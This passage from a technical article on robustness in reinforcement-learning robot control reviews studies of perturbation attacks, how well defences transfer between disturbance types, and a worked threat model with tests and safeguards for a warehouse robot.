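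Slow changes in physics or motor strength are easier to estimate, because the ordinary sensors are still correct and the robot can compare the movement it commanded with the movement it made.

### What an unrealistic attack can show

An attacker with fewer restrictions can do everything a realistic attacker can. If a proof, such as a certificate from randomised smoothing, shows that an agent withstands the less restricted attacker, the agent also withstands the realistic one. A failed search for an attack does not prove that the agent withstands either.

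When an unrealistic attack succeeds, the tester should add real-world limits one at a time and train a new attacker after each. The robot's safety may depend on whichever limit removes the failure. Suppose an attacker who can change the tilt reading freely makes a robot fall, but an attacker limited to 0.3 degrees per step does not. This suggests the robot can cope with ordinary drift in its estimator. Intruders who can write to the tilt data are not bound by that limit, so protecting against them requires securing the data.

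Physical feasibility should also determine how large the image changes in a test are. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a policy that controls robot arms from camera images and instructions, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur altered the images by only about 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A brightness change about seven times as large barely reduced it. Performance here means how closely the arm followed a recorded demonstration, not how often it completed the task, but the difference is still too large to ignore. Measured by change in pixel values, the brightness change would be the more severe test, but a dirty lens in a real workplace would produce something closer to the blur.

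Hardware tests count for more than simulated ones, except when the change can also happen by accident. A designer has reason to test on a wet floor even if nobody has demonstrated an attack that uses one, because floors get wet without an attacker.

### Does protection carry over?

A designer would prefer one defence that covers everything. Chen and colleagues tested 20 training algorithms under 220 conditions, on tasks that included walking, moving objects, navigation and driving, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. They scored returns on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a good one. Under the mildest changes, methods designed for robustness scored 10.3 points higher on average than standard ones. Under the strongest changes, such as gravity 40% above or below normal, the advantage fell to 5.1 points.

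These averages measure a narrower kind of robustness than one would expect from 220 conditions. Most of the conditions altered gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction or wind, a few altered actions, and none falsified observations.

A separate test on Hopper covered observations, actions, physics and delays. Domain randomisation with SAC did best under altered physics and under delays, although its training varied only gravity, body shape and motor strength, by up to 10%. ATLA with memory and smoothness regularisation, which trains against false observations, did best under them and also under altered actions.

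So some protection carries over. This is slightly surprising for ATLA, because the line-following example suggests that a less sensitive policy should correct movement errors less well. Training under attack may teach a gait that stays further from falling, which helps no matter what causes a stumble. The ATLA agents also trained for about 5 million steps, and ordinary PPO agents for 2 million, so longer training may explain part of the result.

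The result does not extend to slow sensor errors. The false observations in this test came from random noise and a gradient attack, both of which change at every step. RobustRLlib includes an option to hold a sensor offset for a whole episode, but none of the published observation settings for Hopper uses it.

*SoK*, a survey by Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), takes the more pessimistic view that adversarial training protects only against the specific attack used in training. The Hopper result suggests that this is too strong a claim about types of attack. The claim fits attack size better, as the fixed-strength training of Schott and colleagues showed.

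Other comparisons show where protection stops:

- Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, tested ATLA on a task in which a robot arm opens a door, with the door's distance and the height of its handle changing together. ATLA did worse than RSC, a method that trains agents not to rely on misleading correlations. They also added random noise to HalfCheetah's observations and actions, and standard agents lost performance fastest when they had trained without the noise.
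- *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a method called DROCO that trains on stored data. It lost 37.9% of its performance under the strongest deliberately chosen perturbation, compared with 73.6% and 84.0% for two competitors. But even the mildest change in body shape cost it 42.1%.
- *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) reports that walking policies trained on stored data were more vulnerable to altered actions than policies trained by interaction. Adding altered actions to the stored data did not significantly help.

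A plausible reason for the last result is that an agent learns to recover from a wrong movement by experiencing what happens next, and stored data may contain few recoveries. A team that trains on stored data should therefore not assume that adversarial training will work as it does in a simulator.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, combined disturbances did more damage than any single disturbance. The researchers gave Hopper altered friction, masses and motor strength, pushes of 119 newtons, noisy torques and delayed actions all at once, with ranges adapted from work on a humanoid. They also combined several disturbances in a task where an arm pushes an object. Both methods tested fell below half of their normal scores. Some of the ranges for the arm were extremely wide, with joint damping up to 1,800 times normal, so Hopper is the more informative case.

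Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from published benchmarks and their own small grid world. The ranking of methods depended on which part of the control loop was altered, and no method was best in every case. They recommend that anyone claiming robustness state what changed and whether it changed before or during use. The word "robust" is useful to a buyer only as part of a specification such as "robust to 3 degrees of tilt error that drifts by up to 0.3 degrees per step".

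### Why random training copes with drift but not with a trained pusher

Domain randomisation held up fairly well against slowly drifting physics in the study by Zouitine and colleagues. In the humanoid study by Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded in 94% of runs under random perturbations but in none against a trained attacker. The number of possibilities explains much of the difference.

Three physical parameters with ten levels each have 1,000 combinations. If a trainer draws one combination at random for each episode, 3,000 episodes will cover about 95% of them. Slow drift in the parameters adds little that is new, because at any moment the physics are nearly fixed and similar to what the robot has already trained under.

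Pushes also vary in timing, direction and strength. Suppose a push is dangerous only if it arrives in a particular tenth of the stride, from one particular direction out of eight, and with a strength that one random push in five has. A random push then has a 1 in 400 chance of meeting all three conditions. If toppling the robot takes two such pushes in a row, the chance that two random pushes will do it is 1 in 160,000. A trained attacker that observes the robot's joints can deliver both pushes whenever the robot is vulnerable.

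More random training would make the robot meet the dangerous pair more often, but the pair would still be a tiny share of its experience. Domain randomisation usually maximises the average return, and a policy that ignores such a rare event loses almost none of that return. The same is true of rare combinations of physical parameters, which is why domain randomisation did worse than M2TD3 under the worst fixed physics. It did well under drift partly because the attackers seldom reached those combinations.

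Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their physics tests on Hopper included a 20% loss of motor strength over 1,000 steps, and pushes in a random direction at regular intervals. Domain randomisation did best, but none of these disturbances depended on what the robot was doing.

Loads, floors and worn parts do not react to the robot's movements, so training with random variations in them is a reasonable choice. Where timing matters, the designer needs a trained attacker, at least for testing.

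### A threat model for a warehouse robot

This example uses a wheeled robot that carries crates between shelves. It weighs 150 kilograms, carries up to 100 kilograms, drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and makes 20 decisions a second. A policy trained by reinforcement learning steers it using a camera, a LiDAR, an estimate of its position and heading, and speed commands from a central computer. Published error measurements for such robots appear to be scarce, so the figures here are invented and a designer would have to replace them.

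| Channel | Range of error or variation | Largest change per step | Reversal time | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading estimate | 2° either way | 0.1° | 40 steps (2 s) | sensor drift |
| Position estimate | 4 cm either way | 0.5 cm | 16 steps (0.8 s) | wheel slip |
| Speed command | 1.5 m/s either way | no limit | 1 step (0.05 s) | intruder on the wireless network |
| Camera image | printed sheet 30 cm wide | fixed in the scene | undefined | poster, label or deliberate patch |
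| Braking force | up to 20% too low | fixed for a journey | none | wear |
| Load | 0 to 100 kg | jumps at loading | undefined | ordinary work |
| Floor friction coefficient | 0.3 to 0.8 | jumps at a spill | undefined | water or dust |

The designer can obtain the figures for heading and position by comparing the robot's estimates with measurements from overhead cameras, much as Shi and colleagues used motion capture. The test journeys should include cold starts, full loads and dirty floors. If the heading error stays below 2 degrees on 300 independent journeys, the designer can say with 95% confidence that it exceeds 2 degrees on no more than about 1% of such journeys. With many journeys a day, even 1% could mean frequent larger errors, so the tests should cover heading errors of up to 3 degrees.

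A robot with a heading error of 3 degrees moves sideways by 5.2 centimetres for every metre it drives. If it has 20 centimetres of clearance in an aisle and corrects its position and heading at floor markers every 3 metres, the heading error alone moves it 15.7 centimetres sideways, which is within the clearance. Adding the 4-centimetre position error brings the total to 19.7 centimetres and leaves 3 millimetres of clearance. As with ANYmal, two errors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Placing the markers every 2 metres reduces the total to 14.5 centimetres.

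The stopping distance depends on the delay $t$, the speed $v$, the braking force $F$, the mass $m$ and the friction coefficient $\mu$:

$$D=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a},\qquad a=\min\!\Big(\frac Fm,\ \mu g\Big)$$

Suppose the brakes provide 500 newtons when new and the delay is two steps, or 0.1 seconds. An empty robot on a dry floor stops in 0.49 metres. A full load and worn brakes increase this to 0.85 metres. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 doesn't change that distance, because the worn brakes still limit deceleration more than the floor does. At 0.15, the floor becomes the limit and the distance rises to 0.91 metres. A stopping zone of one metre covers all these cases, while a zone based on tests with an empty robot would be about half as long.

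The tests can go from cheap to expensive:

1. Run the simulator with heading, position, braking, load and friction each at both ends of its range. That makes 32 combinations, which is few enough to try all of them on every important route.
2. Draw values at random within the ranges. Chen and colleagues specify each disturbance by its source, the quantity affected, how it is generated, its size, how often it is redrawn, any schedule and the random seed. This is a good template, because it forces the tester to say whether an error lasts for one step or a whole journey.
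3. Train rate-limited attackers on heading and position together, then add speed commands. Loosen the limit on change per step in stages.
4. Put optimised patches on crates and shelves, along with random patches for comparison, and include blurred images.
5. Repeat the worst cases on the real robot at low speed with soft obstacles, and report the number of trials.

Each test should record collisions, near misses and recovery time as well as reward. In a simulated task from RobustRLlib, two methods each opened a drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but one stayed within its joint-strain limit in 84% of episodes and the other, which used domain randomisation, never did.

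For the defences, it makes sense to start with those that do not depend on what the network has learned:

1. Add a separate rule that brakes when the LiDAR detects anything within the stopping zone. It should act directly on the brakes, so that a patch or a false command cannot override it. Someone could still stop the robot by leaving a box in its path, which costs time but is much better than a collision.
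2. Sign the speed commands, and let the commanded speed change by at most 0.1 metres per second per step. An intruder then needs 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, to go from full speed forwards to full speed backwards, instead of one step. Emergency stops must bypass this limit.
3. Place floor markers close enough together to keep the combined position and heading error within the clearance.
4. Weigh the load, monitor the brakes and reduce the top speed when stopping takes longer than planned.
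5. Train the policy with domain randomisation over the measured loads, friction and braking forces, including sudden changes in friction during a journey.
6. If trained attackers still cause failures, fine-tune against them in a small share of the training runs. Then train new attackers with different settings.
7. Add a moving average only if the remaining errors are fast. At 20 decisions a second, averaging three readings adds 50 milliseconds of delay, and the robot travels another 7.5 centimetres before it responds.

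The LiDAR rule also needs testing, since glass, shiny film and overhanging loads can be hard for a LiDAR to detect. A bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor would cover some of those cases, if it can also stop the robot without going through the policy.
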